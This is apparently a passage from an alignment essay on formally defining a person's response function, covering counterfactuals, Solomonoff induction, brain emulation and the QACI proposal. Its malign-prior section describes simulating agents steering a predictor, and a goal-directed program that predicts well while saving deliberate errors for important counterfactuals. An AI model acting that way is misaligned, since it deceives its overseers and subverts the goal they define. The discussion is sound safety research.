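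A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird discussed a glass that is still fragile but wouldn't break if struck, because it is surrounded by packing material. *Teleological Dispositions* uses Bird's example of a poison, which is disposed to kill even if the person who swallows it could take the antidote. If the council copies every reply to its leader, and Anna thinks the leader is a fool, her good manners may mask her opinion of him. A *mimic* produces the effect without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart, so the dish ends up broken although it isn't fragile. Similarly, if Anna's grandson answers every e-mail that contains the word "router", we won't learn anything about her from those replies, even though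 they come from her address.

Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by describing the conditions more fully. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is *not* disposed to break when struck, only when struck without the packing. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that this makes it hard to explain why so many people see the cases as counterexamples. Lewis suspected that the dispute over masks might only be about book-keeping. For H it nearly is, because H is the conditional and doesn't need to match any disposition. The setting e records whether the council leader gets a copy, and the definition can require that Anna write the reply herself. The examples leave H well defined, but they refute the common inference from what Anna would say to what she thinks.

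We could try to repair the inference by holding Anna's opinion fixed. Lewis does something similar in his own analysis of dispositions, where he considers what would happen if the glass were struck and kept the property that makes it fragile for long enough to break. He warns against holding all of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed, since a glass that can't bend or vibrate can't break either. Likewise, if Anna's brain had to stay exactly as it was at nine, she couldn't read the e-mail, so the snapshot can fix her state only at the start. Holding just her opinion fixed is possible in principle, but somebody would have to identify it among everything else in her head, and the result would describe someone who, unlike Anna, couldn't be moved by any argument.

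Martin's cases are examples of a more general mistake, which R. K. Shope named the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. The mistake is to forget that making the condition true can change the fact one is asking about. Suppose nobody has written to Anna all morning, and we want to learn this from H. The question "Has anyone written to you today?" is useless, because she would truthfully answer "yes, you have". "Have you been thinking about the high street?" has a similar defect. The usual solution is to ask about the time before the message came ("had anyone written to you before this?"), though the answer then depends on her memory.

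### A stimulus is evidence about where it came from

One type of fink deserves more attention when the subject is a person. Lewis considers a thing that changes before the stimulus arrives, because an earlier event causes both the change and the stimulus. He points out that someone defending the simple analysis can exclude such cases by keeping the past fixed, so that the stimulus arrives without the event that usually precedes it. A wire can't detect that the event is missing, but a person may. Suppose the hypothetical e-mail begins "As we agreed on the phone last night". People who receive such messages have nearly always had that call. Anna hasn't, since her snapshot is fixed, so she would probably write back to ask what the sender was talking about.

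In the causal model, an intervention removes the influence of the sender's plans on the message, but Anna still infers those plans from the message. The doctor's patients can do this too. Suppose one in ten of the comfortable patients, when asked, thinks "I must look dreadful" and says yes. Then P(yes | do(asked)) rises from 20% to 28%, although the same number of people are in pain. These patients are mistaken about why they were asked, but 28% is the right value for H because H describes what people say, whether or not they have good grounds for saying it.

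Christiano's 100,000 coin flips that spell a sensible question are an extreme case of the same effect. They come up in *implementing our considered judgment* because he at first trains a machine to predict his answers to questions drawn at random. At eight flips to a character, the coins spell a text of about 2,000 words. Even if 2^25,000 texts of that length were sensible, the probability of fair coins producing one would be 1 in 2^75,000. Someone who had put the chance of a trick at one in a billion should now be practically certain there was one. Christiano hopes the person would still behave sensibly, but he considers their behavior hard to predict and "essentially impossible to test".

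The person at the terminal in his 2012 goal is right to infer that the situation is hypothetical, since no real person has ever had an infinitely powerful computer. H without the terminal provides far fewer clues. At nine o'clock, the hypothetical Anna and the real one are in the same state, so she can't tell from her memories which one she is, only from the message. A message that a real neighbour might have sent is hardly evidence that she is hypothetical, but a gigabyte of numbered moral dilemmas is much stronger evidence, at least for a reader who has heard of response functions, which Anna hasn't. A volunteer from an AI laboratory who knows what the snapshot is for might suspect within a minute that the situation is hypothetical.

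H is still defined if the volunteer suspects the situation isn't real. If he would decide that nothing is at stake and answer carelessly, H returns careless answers, and if he would use the reply to plead for the rights of hypothetical people, it returns the plea. These answers are less useful to anyone who wanted his opinion of the high street, but an unidealised definition can't stipulate that he believes the situation is real, because that would change the person.

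### Ordinary messages and real ones

The simplest remedy is to use only stimuli that look ordinary, and H can help select them. For each file x, we look at the answer Anna would give, starting from the same snapshot, to a second file that contains x followed by the question "Does anything about this message seem strange to you?" We keep x only if she would say no with a probability of at least 99%. This isn't circular, because H already has values for both files. Asking the question may itself arouse suspicion, so the test probably rejects some harmless messages. Its main drawback is that it also rejects many informative ones, such as the four hundred pages of statistics. It also doesn't catch manipulative messages that look normal.

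A stricter rule admits only situations that could really occur. A definition from 2021 does this by using only realistic humans. The rule needs care, because almost anything could occur with some tiny probability. But a cut-off on probability alone would exclude nearly everything, since even an unremarkable 200-word e-mail has well under one chance in 2^100 of arriving in exactly those words. The coins were suspicious because a trick explained the text so much better than chance did. A workable rule should therefore admit a message if it is much more likely to have come from an ordinary sender than from a trick or an experiment.

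Christiano's remedy is to base the training questions on real use. The machine learns to predict which questions people will ask it, then uses that prediction to generate new questions for the person to answer. The person then sees the same kinds of questions as the machine, so a sensible question no longer seems extremely unlikely. The method depends on the quality of the prediction and offers little help with questions that nobody would normally ask.

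Christiano also has the machine ask for his help at random, with a probability of 1% each time it answers a question. In the other 99% of cases, it predicts what he would have said if he had helped. I think this is the better idea, though he introduces it only to save himself work.

A lottery breaks the link between why a question is asked and the state of the person who gets it. If the doctor chose which patients to ask by lottery, 20% of them would say yes, and conditioning would give the same number as intervening. Everyone who reads a question would also be a real person with good reason to believe they are real. But a lottery samples a person's answers on many different days, each to a question that really came up, whereas H is supposed to cover every message that could have reached a single snapshot of the person.

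### Leaving the meaning of "do" to the person

Philosophers still disagree about counterfactuals, so one might prefer not to commit an AI to any account of them. Christiano argues for something like this in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Let U(w) be how good he would judge a world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. An AI that serves him should choose the action a with the highest expected value of U(w) given do(a), but then someone must specify what "do(a)" means and how probable the various worlds are. He therefore replaces U(w) with U′(a), how good he would judge the *action* a to be after the same reflection. The AI then maximises the expected value of U′(a), which does not involve "do".

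Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, but he thinks the feeling is an illusion. The AI still has to work out what its actions would lead to, but the change of notation avoids committing too early to one philosophical definition. He adds that actions may be easier to judge than whole worlds, which are vast. The person reflecting must understand the consequences of each action, but only as well as the AI does, because a consequence the AI can't foresee can't guide its choice. His main doubt is whether a capable AI would work by comparing expected values at all. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he thinks people might be able to leave the subject to an AI.

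However, U′(a) is still defined as what Christiano "would" say if presented with a, so it presupposes an answer to the question it was meant to postpone. The same problem arises if we let Anna's judgement settle what "presented with" means, because we need a meaning for the phrase before we can consult H. If we define H by intervention, its answer might be intervention, and if we define it by conditioning, its answer might be conditioning. Anna's judgement would then give us no reason to prefer either definition. Each definition could also produce an H whose answer is the other one.

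*Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* claims that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. If so, some circularity is unavoidable. Stalnaker also doubts that anyone can explain closeness between worlds without using counterfactuals. A philosopher who wants to understand the word "would" can accept this circularity, since people already agree about the match and the doctor's patients. But a formal definition of H needs a fixed starting point, which we can supply by stipulating that "presented with x" means an intervention on a single message, with the snapshot held fixed. Anna's answers can then help decide what "do" should mean for the AI's own actions without circularity.

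## Defining the function as the simplest program that fits the data

Stipulating an intervention specifies how a message reaches Anna, but not how her reply depends on it, so we need another way to determine the function g in the causal model. One option is to record what Anna reads and writes, and define H by the simplest programs that reproduce the record.

Suppose Anna agrees to spend some weeks in a closed room with a screen and a keyboard. She types replies to messages on the screen, and a computer stores both. Apart from her meals, nothing else goes in or out. In a comment on the question *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says that one of the two big ideas in his 2012 post is to put a human in a box and take the simplest model consistent with the observed inputs and outputs. Bostrom calls the arrangement the "crypt".

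### Weighing the programs

Let R be the record, which consists of n messages and Anna's reply to each. We consider every program that reads messages one at a time and writes a reply to each before reading the next. A great many of them reproduce R exactly. The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Let W(R) be the total weight of the programs that reproduce R, and let W(R, x, a) be the total weight of those that also reply a when the next message is x. Then

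H(a | x) = W(R, x, a) / Σ W(R, x, b),

where the sum runs over all possible replies b. The snapshot is Anna at the moment the record stops.

Suppose only three programs reproduce R, with lengths of 5,000, 5,003 and 5,010 bits. Given a new message, the shortest outputs "against" and the other two output "for". Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/8 : 1/1024, so H gives "against" a probability of 1/1.126, or about 89%.

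Here the probabilities come entirely from disagreement between programs. Anna's replies also vary by chance, and a program can represent this by including extra bits that determine the outcome of each chance event. Alternatively, the definition can weight probability distributions by the lengths of their shortest descriptions. The two approaches agree up to a constant factor when the task is to predict a sequence (*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, 2026).

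*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out the standard formula, which has no separate inputs. M(z) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with the string z, where ℓ is the program's length, and the probability of the next bit is M of the longer string divided by M of the shorter one. If we applied this to Anna's whole correspondence, a program would gain weight by predicting the messages she receives as well as her replies. Treating those messages as inputs avoids this.

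This definition still has the problem of the doctor who asks the right patients, because a simple program fitted to the record of her rounds would answer yes 69% of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose the messages at random.

Christiano later remarked that "the box part was never necessary". He doesn't argue the point at length, but a possible reason is that the formula requires only a list of what Anna read and what she replied, so it would work equally well if she had read the messages at home. The box keeps out unrecorded influences, but a program can treat those as chance events, as H does with the telephone. The lottery doesn't require confining anyone either.

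The brain recordings in Christiano's 2012 definition could hold far more information than Anna's typing, although nobody can yet record a whole human brain in the necessary detail. The list of messages and replies from the room shows what went in and what came out, but a brain recording doesn't mark either, so someone has to specify which signals in the optic nerve correspond to text on the screen and which finger movements count as a reply. A single still picture of the brain would be worse, because the shortest program that reproduces it may be little more than a good image compressor.

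### What Solomonoff's bound covers

Ray Solomonoff proposed this method of prediction in the 1960s. Its main attraction is a guarantee about errors, which are usually measured by *log loss*. A predictor that gave the actual answer a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/1024 loses ten. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that the weighted mixture of all programs never has a much higher log loss than any single program.

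The mixture's probability for the whole record is a sum with one term for each model. For a model of Anna that is k bits long, that term is 2^(−k) times the probability the model gives the record, so the mixture's probability is at least that large. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most k bits more than the model's, however long the record is. If k is 100 and the model gave every actual reply a probability of 1, the mixture can have given the actual reply a probability of 1/1024 at most ten times.

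The proof assumes nothing about where the replies come from. A related result, described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), assumes that a computable probability distribution generates the sequence. Under that assumption, enough observations lead to accurate predictions of future ones.

For a model of a brain, however, k is very large. An adult brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and one bit for each would make k about 10^14. If Anna wrote 2,000 words a day for fifty years, she would produce about 36 million words, or less than two billion bits of text. Even a predictor that treated every bit as a coin toss would lose no more than that, so a bound of 10^14 bits is useless here. The bound also applies to cruder models, which have a smaller k. If 10,000 bits can specify a model in which Anna nearly always sides with the shopkeepers, the mixture will soon predict as well as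 that model.

The more basic limitation is that the bound adds up losses only on messages Anna received. If two programs both reproduce R but give opposite replies to every message outside it, the bound treats them alike, and only their lengths can distinguish them. A program that models Anna correctly except when a message mentions Sundays needs extra instructions for the exception, and 40 extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of about a trillion. H therefore gives the right replies to messages she never received only if the programs that model her are shorter than the other programs that reproduce R, and no theorem establishes that they are.

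Drawing the messages at random from a large collection helps somewhat. If the experimenter draws n messages, a total excess loss of at most k bits means an average of at most k/n bits per message. A small average is also evidence about the messages that weren't drawn, since they were just as likely to be picked. But it is little evidence about rare kinds of message, and no evidence about kinds that the collection leaves out.

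Nobody can compute the mixture, even in principle. Sterkenburg explains this with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against a universal method of induction. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable. H still has definite values. A computer can approach M from below by running more programs for longer, though it can't calculate how close it has come.

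### A universe in place of a person

In December 2011, Christiano warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best (shortest) specification of a person's behaviour will essentially consist of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the person alone.

The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking out one cubic metre at one second takes about 330 bits. Nobody knows how many bits the laws of physics and the starting conditions need, but even if they took a million, a program that computes the universe and copies what happens at Anna's keyboard would be far shorter than a list of 10^14 synapses.

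Such a program predicts Anna's actual replies perfectly without reading the messages, because the universe it computes already contains the people who wrote them. If we feed it a message about Sundays that nobody sent, it will still output her reply to the message about Saturdays that she really got. A program that puts the new message on the computed screen needs extra instructions, which make it longer without improving its fit to the record. H would then return the same reply for every message, so it would not describe how her replies depend on what she reads.

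Truly random messages would solve this if physics is not deterministic, because a program that ignores its inputs would have to store the result of every draw. If each message depends on ten random bits and the instructions for reading messages take 5,000 bits, the program that reads them becomes shorter after 500 messages. In a deterministic universe, drawing messages at random doesn't help, because every draw follows from the starting conditions.

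Penalising slow programs counts against computing a universe, which takes much longer than computing a brain, but the best-known version of this penalty is too small to matter. The *speed prior* divides a program's weight by roughly the number of steps it takes, which is equivalent to lengthening the program by the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. By one well-known estimate, the observable universe has performed about 10^120 elementary operations, so its penalty is about 400 bits, which is negligible compared with 10^14 bits. A strict time limit would exclude the universe altogether, but it has to be long enough to allow a model of Anna.

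### Programs with somebody else inside

A more disturbing hazard is that other agents could manipulate the definition. Suppose some simple set of physical laws, perhaps unlike ours, gives rise to a civilisation with vast computing power. Its members work out that people elsewhere are defining a goal by the simplest programs that fit R. They simulate Anna's experiment, write out R exactly at some easily described place, and follow it with a reply of their choosing. The program that computes their universe and reads from that place fits R as well as the best model of Anna does.

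If that program is 20 bits shorter than the best model of Anna, it gets 2^20 (about a million) times the weight. If its next reply is "for" and the model's is "against", H gives "for" a probability of 99.9999%. More observations won't correct this as long as the two programs agree about them.

Twenty bits is a small margin. A model that gives each of Anna's actual replies a probability of 95%, because the telephone might have rung, loses about 0.07 bits per reply. A rival that computes whether the telephone rang loses nothing, so it gains 20 bits on the first model in about 270 replies. The choice of programming language can matter far more. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the standard result that any two universal machines give probabilities that differ by at most constant factors, and reports that theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. But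 if translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, the factor can be as large as 2^1000. The definition of H has to specify a machine, and that choice alone could decide which of the two programs the definition selects.

The agents could also control the result without falsifying the reply. Christiano pointed out that an agent who can alter the person's surroundings can do this without the person noticing. For example, the agents might leave a leaflet about road deaths on Anna's table at ten to nine. The program would then output exactly what she would write after reading the leaflet, even though no such leaflet was ever in her real kitchen.

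The person in the experiment can also create a hazard. *Timeless decision theory* advises agents to choose as if they were deciding the result of their reasoning wherever anyone computes or predicts it. A subject who follows that advice and knows that others are trying to describe her may shape her replies to influence whoever uses the description. This is only a nuisance for an unidealised H, because the replies are still hers. Christiano thought changing the measure of complexity might remove some of these hazards one at a time, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

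### The malign prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior may be *malign*, meaning that agents inside its programs could deliberately steer its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument at greater length, with examples. Since then the discussion has been more about prediction in general than about predicting a person's answers, but one of its test cases closely resembles H.

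*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that has to say in advance what a human will report after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Aliens guess how the predictor's data might begin and prepare false continuations, such as a manipulative message. Excluding their simulations as unreal wouldn't be enough, because the aliens could turn actual planets into "zoos" that resemble Earth and send in nanobots to influence the person in the room. The post considers giving more weight to planets that matter more, but offers little hope of finding a measure of importance that aliens couldn't exploit.

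The post also argues that the speed prior probably wouldn't work, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is a zoo without computing the zoo. A reader asked how such a program could know what to output without simulating the aliens. That seems a good question, since controlling H requires particular replies, and the program couldn't work those out from a general suspicion that somebody is interfering.

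The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*. The argument works only if there is a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem has fast and slow methods. The gap is easier to accept for H than for a working predictor, because H doesn't require anyone to run the prior. But knowing which record a distant experimenter will feed into the prior takes much more than understanding the prior in general.

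In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth says he used to be sceptical because he believed that a sound method of induction would give simulators only as much weight as they deserve. He now thinks that the universal prior gives them too much, because it doesn't include the assumption that its user is part of the universe. The prior doesn't favour data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star, so an ordinary program needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. A program containing simulators doesn't need most of these bits, because the simulators care only about influencing decision-makers.

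Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. If the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours, both programs contain those laws, some starting conditions and an address, so they should be about equally long. Wei Dai concludes that if the simulators run a trillion copies of us, the copies together far outweigh the original. A later commenter on the post denies that the number of copies gives this advantage. Picking out one copy in a trillion takes about 40 bits of address, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion (2^40) and so roughly cancels the effect of having more copies.

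Wyeth also lists what the simulators' universe would need. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late date takes many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a lot about universes they can never visit and have plenty of spare computing power, and they may have to coordinate with other simulators who want something different. Our own universe must also be computable. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". Opinions differ widely among the posts on LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026. The title of a 2022 post accepts that the prior is malign but adds that it's "not a big deal", while a 2024 post calls the argument a special case of a simpler one.

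Wyeth's reassurance is partly that a predictor learns, because the programs that predicted interference lose weight each time the simulators could have interfered and didn't. Wei Dai replies that simulators can stop a copy after interfering and start a new one from the untouched history. In any case, this learning helps little with H, because nobody will ever observe the replies to messages that were not sent.

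The same point came up in the discussion of error bounds under Wyeth's post. One reader proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time, which makes the mixture computable and keeps an error bound like Solomonoff's. Another replied that a program with goals of its own could stay well within the bound by predicting correctly nearly all the time, saving its errors for an important moment or for "counterfactuals that are unlikely to be chosen". Such errors matter more for H than for an ordinary predictor, because every row of H's table except one is such a counterfactual.

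The case for actual simulators rests on assumptions that nobody can check, and Wyeth may well be right that simulators make no difference in practice. But H has a problem even without them, because the program that ignores its messages also fits the record perfectly and requires no hostile agents. Anyone who wants to rely on this definition has to show that such programs have little weight, and neither the bound nor the record shows this.

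### Are minds too fragile?

A different worry is that minds are fragile. If a simulation gets a few details of a brain wrong, the simulated person might go mad or lose her sympathy for wheelchair users, so a definition that depends on finding the right program would have to be perfect.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a slightly wrong simulation will start to make bad predictions, but says this makes a person easier to specify, because observations quickly rule out the wrong models. He compares the brain to a computer: flipping random bits in a computer's memory harms the computer, but this hardly affects our predictions unless we expect bits to flip.

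The reply works well for errors common enough to show up in tests. A model that gets one reply in a hundred wrong has about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 independent tests, and a simulated Anna who has gone mad would very likely fail within an afternoon. But a model that goes wrong on only one message in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing the same 1,000 tests. If those rare messages are long files on unfamiliar moral questions, they may be the ones that somebody wants H to answer. The reply also doesn't address programs that match the record perfectly and differ from Anna only on messages outside it.

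Christiano adds that nobody should use a definition of a mind to specify values directly. He would use such a definition only to point to something more robust, such as "do whatever it is that people want", with the advice to ask people when the time comes. A simulated Anna who misjudges the traffic figures could still recommend asking the real Anna, so small errors are much less dangerous, as long as the program is in fact a model of Anna.

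## Defining the function through physics and a brain

If somebody built a program from a scan of Anna's brain, it would model her by construction, so they wouldn't need to search for a program that happens to fit her replies. The builder would also decide where a message goes in, so the message would affect what the program computes, unlike in a program that computes a whole universe. However, the builder also has to decide what to include in the model, and each decision changes H.

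### An emulation with an input channel

Let E be the emulation. It starts from the snapshot s in the setting e, receives the message x, and uses a string r of m random bits to settle every chance event in Anna's nerve cells. After one simulated hour it returns whatever she has sent. H is the share of random strings that lead to each answer:

H(a | x, s, e) = (number of strings r for which E(s, e, x, r) = a) / 2^m.

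Nerve cells are noisy, and a signal that reaches the gap between two of them often fails to cross it. Replacing each chance event with its average would make the program simpler and its output repeatable. But if Anna would oppose the closure 51% of the time, the averaged program may oppose it every time.

Anna reads with her eyes, so the faithful way to deliver a message is to simulate the light from her screen falling on her retinas. Feeding the text straight into the language areas of her brain would be quicker, but then she would never misread a word or skip a paragraph, as the real Anna might. Her other senses need input too. If she could see the e-mail but couldn't feel her chair or hear the kettle, she would write that something was terribly wrong with her instead of writing about the high street. The emulation therefore has to include a simulation of her kitchen that convinces her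 for an hour.

The emulation also needs a body, because hormones and sugar reach the brain through the blood, and a diagram of nerve connections shows neither. If the emulation holds Anna's stress hormones at their nine o'clock level, she stays calm while reading an e-mail that would have made her furious. If it supplies a standard amount of blood sugar when she skipped breakfast, it simulates her as though she had eaten.

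How much detail the program simulates inside the brain probably matters most for long messages. Connections between nerve cells change as people learn. If the program keeps them fixed, Anna may still remember the last sentence she read, but by the tenth page of traffic statistics she may have forgotten the first page. H would then be nearly right for one-line questions but badly wrong for long files.

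Once the builder has made these choices, there are two ways to use E. The first is to define H as whatever E returns. This makes H fully definite, but errors in the scan become part of the definition. If E returns "for" where the living Anna would have written "against", then "for" is the correct value of H. The second is to judge E by what the living Anna would write, but then E is only a predictor, like her sister, and something else has to define H. The first option seems reasonable only if there is good evidence that E is very close to Anna, and nobody could test this directly on messages she never received.

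### How far emulation has got

The fruit fly is the main test case. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the FlyWire Consortium completed the first *connectome* of a female fruit fly in 2023. A connectome maps the connections between nerve cells, and this one covers a brain of about 140,000 cells. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much they can learn from such a map about what the cells do. One encouraging result is a simulation of the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, published in *Nature* in September 2024. The simulation accurately predicted which cells in living flies respond to different visual stimuli.

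A map of the brain leaves out the body. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system that also traces its links to the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a system of distributed local circuits, which challenges the idea that one centre controls behaviour. If people are similar, an emulation of Anna's brain alone lacks part of what controls her behaviour. But writing an opinion probably depends less on such local circuits than walking does.

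The 2025 paper *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* turns the FlyWire connectome into an artificial neural network that controls a simulated fly. The simulated fly can start walking, walk straight and turn. Networks of this type normally need training to set whatever the wiring doesn't specify, so the result is good evidence that a fly's wiring can produce walking, but weaker evidence that the program works as a fly does.

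The startup Eon Systems makes the boldest claim, that it has emulated a complete fly brain in a simulated body. The company's account in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* describes several behaviours driven by the emulated brain's own circuits. It also says the earlier brain model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Philip Shiu and colleagues built that model and tested it on feeding and grooming, so the figure covers a small part of what a fly does. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon released code for the brain model, which is based on Shiu's 2024 paper, but not for the new part that connects it to the body. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the movement comes from the brain.

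*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes one programmer's attempt to rebuild the fly. He first thought that stimulating the sugar-sensing cells made the fly walk towards food, which would have looked like a choice, but he was wrong. Sceptics quoted in Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* object that the scan lacks critical motor neurons and that the model has no memory and can't learn. A fly can walk without learning anything, but a model of Anna would need memory, because she has to remember a question long enough to answer it.

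Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and a human brain eventually. A mouse brain has 70 million nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's and 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

Other obstacles may be worse than size. The fly maps come from electron microscopy, which requires cutting a dead brain into thin slices, so Anna could not answer anything after being mapped this way. Also, the wiring comes from one fly and the behaviour used to test it comes from others. This is fine for walking, which healthy flies all do in much the same way. But H has to capture what distinguishes Anna from her sister, and no experiment on flies has attempted anything like that.

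### Finding the conversation in a model of the world

A complete model of the world would already contain everything that the builder of an emulation has to add by hand, from the blood sugar to the kettle. If we had such a model, we could find the e-mail in it, substitute a different one and simulate the next hour according to the laws of physics. Nobody would have to scan Anna or decide which parts of her matter.

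This is the idea behind QACI, a proposal that Tamsin Leake developed with Julia Persson at the research organisation Orthogonal. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", the stretch of time between a question and its answer, rerun with a different question. Leake and Persson set out the full mathematics in 2023 in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

In the physical part of the setup, a computer generates a very large random file q and shows it to Anna. The real file is gibberish, so she has nothing to answer. But she knows that if she ever opens one containing a readable question, she should spend a set interval answering it. In Leake's version, the interval lasts about a week, and nobody starts the AI until it is over.

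A mathematical definition can use the gibberish to locate Anna's desk without mentioning her street, her planet or the laws of physics. This works because a particular string of a million random bits will almost certainly not occur anywhere else by chance.

The definition starts from a probability distribution over worlds. Each world has an initial state, which also determines its laws, and a rule that gives the probabilities of later states. Simpler worlds get more weight. Within a world, the weight of a state is inversely proportional to the square of the number of computing steps needed to reach it. A state reached after 10^100 steps has its weight divided by 10^200, a loss of about 660 bits. If the weight halved with every step instead, the state would lose 10^100 bits and have practically no weight.

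Two more files help select the right world. Leake and Persson suggest using a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's own code or a large language model. One file must exist before q, and the other must exist after q but before the AI starts.

### Taking a file out and putting another in

To replace q, the definition needs a pair of programs, f and g. The program f splits a state of the world, ω, into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. The program g puts a world back together from a file and τ:

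f(ω) = (q, τ)

g(x, τ) = the world with x in place of q

f(g(x, τ)) = (x, τ) for every x of the same length as q.

The last line requires that f find the new file in the new world and that everything else be unchanged according to f. Messages shorter than q need padding, since x must be as long as q.

Many pairs satisfy these conditions, so the definition weights them:

weight = simplicity(f, g) × nearness(ω) × average over x of [shared past(ω, g(x, τ)) / running time of f and g].

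The simplicity term works like the universal prior, and it stops f from cheating. A program that ignored the world and printed q from its own memory would have to contain all million random bits, at a cost of a factor of 2^1,000,000. The description of τ costs nothing, however large τ is. Nearness favours states close in time to the point where the search begins. The shared past of two states is

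shared past(ω, ω′) = Σ P(p) · P(ω | p) · P(ω′ | p),

where the sum runs over earlier states p. It is high when the actual world and the altered one could both easily have grown out of the same past.

### A world of three bits

Leake introduces these programs with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules, but a smaller world is enough to show what can go wrong.

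Suppose the whole world at nine o'clock consists of three bits. The first is the message on Anna's screen, where 1 means "Should the council close the high street to cars?" and 0 means "Should it keep the high street open to cars?". The second is her opinion, which is 1 if she wants the street open to cars and 0 if she wants it closed to them. The third is the sender's copy of the message. By ten there is a fourth bit, her reply, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. She says yes exactly when the first two bits differ.

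The actual world is 111, so Anna answers "no" to the question about closing the street. We want to know what she would say to the other question, and the right answer is obviously "yes". The file to find is the single bit 1, and the replacement is 0. Suppose that f and g merely relabel the eight possible worlds without losing information. Then for each of the seven worlds other than 111, some pair of programs satisfies all the conditions and produces that world:

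| World after the replacement | What has changed | Anna's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | message | yes |
| 101 | opinion | yes |
| 110 | sender's copy | no |
| 010 | message and sender's copy | yes |
| 001 | message and opinion | no |
| 100 | opinion and sender's copy | yes |
| 000 | all three | no |

If all seven worlds had equal weight, H would give "yes" a probability of 4/7, or 57%. If programs that change one bit are the simplest, and each further change adds four bits to a program's length, the weights are 1 for one change, 1/16 for two and 1/256 for three, and the probability of "yes" rises to 67%. Simplicity alone doesn't separate the message from Anna's opinion or the sender's copy, because all three bits are 1.

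The shared past does better. Suppose that at eight o'clock Anna's opinion is already settled, and a coin then decides the message and the sender's copy together. Only 111 and 010 can arise from that past, each with a probability of 1/2, so their shared past is 1/4. For the other six worlds it is zero. H now gives "yes" with certainty. (The average over x also includes the message that really arrived, for which every pair does equally well. That makes a difference with one-bit messages but hardly any with a file of a million bits, so we can leave it out.)

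The surviving world is the one where the coin landed the other way. The plain intervention 011, in which only Anna's screen changes, fails because no past leads to a screen that disagrees with the sender's copy. *QACI*, a post on the problem of locating the files, raises this possibility: if quantum randomness produces the question, replacing it might mean finding the branch of a many-worlds universe in which the file came out differently. This does little harm, because the coin works like the lottery among the doctor's patients and doesn't depend on what Anna thinks.

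If Anna's opinion also depends on chance, H can give the right answer mostly for the wrong reason. Suppose that a second coin toss at half past eight determines whether a neighbour drops in and changes her mind. The worlds 101, 010 and 000 now share the actual world's past equally. H gives "yes", the right answer, more than 99%, but about 94% of the total weight comes from 101, where Anna has changed her mind and is still answering the old question.

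### Why the answer carries a signature

Identifying the reply is another problem. In the world 010, the four bits at ten o'clock are 0101. A program that searches them for a 1 ("yes") or a 0 ("no") finds each in two places, so the search can't determine which answer Anna wrote. Long answers are less likely to appear by chance, but the word "no" is on millions of computers at any moment.

Leake and Persson therefore have Anna's computer sign her reply. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random and changes completely when one letter of the text changes. The signed reply is

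hash(a followed by x), followed by a.

The search looks for this whole string, which should exist only where somebody has computed the hash for that answer to that question. Without the signature, the definition would return whichever answers are easiest to find, though one reader of the formalisation complained that they saw no purpose in it.

The signature also removes many of the wrong replacements. If a program changes Anna's opinion or the sender's copy but leaves the old question on her screen, her computer signs the reply with the old question, and the search finds nothing. In the two-coin version, this eliminates 101. Only 010 and 000 remain, with weights of 1/16 and 1/256, so "yes" gets 16/17 of the remaining weight, or 94%. The other 6% comes from a program that replaces the message correctly but also changes Anna's opinion.

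We can now write down the whole definition. Let v be one complete hypothesis, consisting of a world and the locations of q and the two identifying files, and let w(v) be its weight. Let N_v(a, x) be the total weight of the places where a signed answer a turns up after the replacement. Then

H(a | x) = Σ w(v) · N_v(a, x) / Σ N_v(b, x),

where the first sum runs over all hypotheses with at least one signed answer, the second runs over all answers b, and the weights w(v) add up to one. Dividing by the second sum prevents a hypothesis from losing weight just because its answers are hard to find. Leake and Persson normalise one step later, after interpreting the answers as mathematics, but for the same reason.

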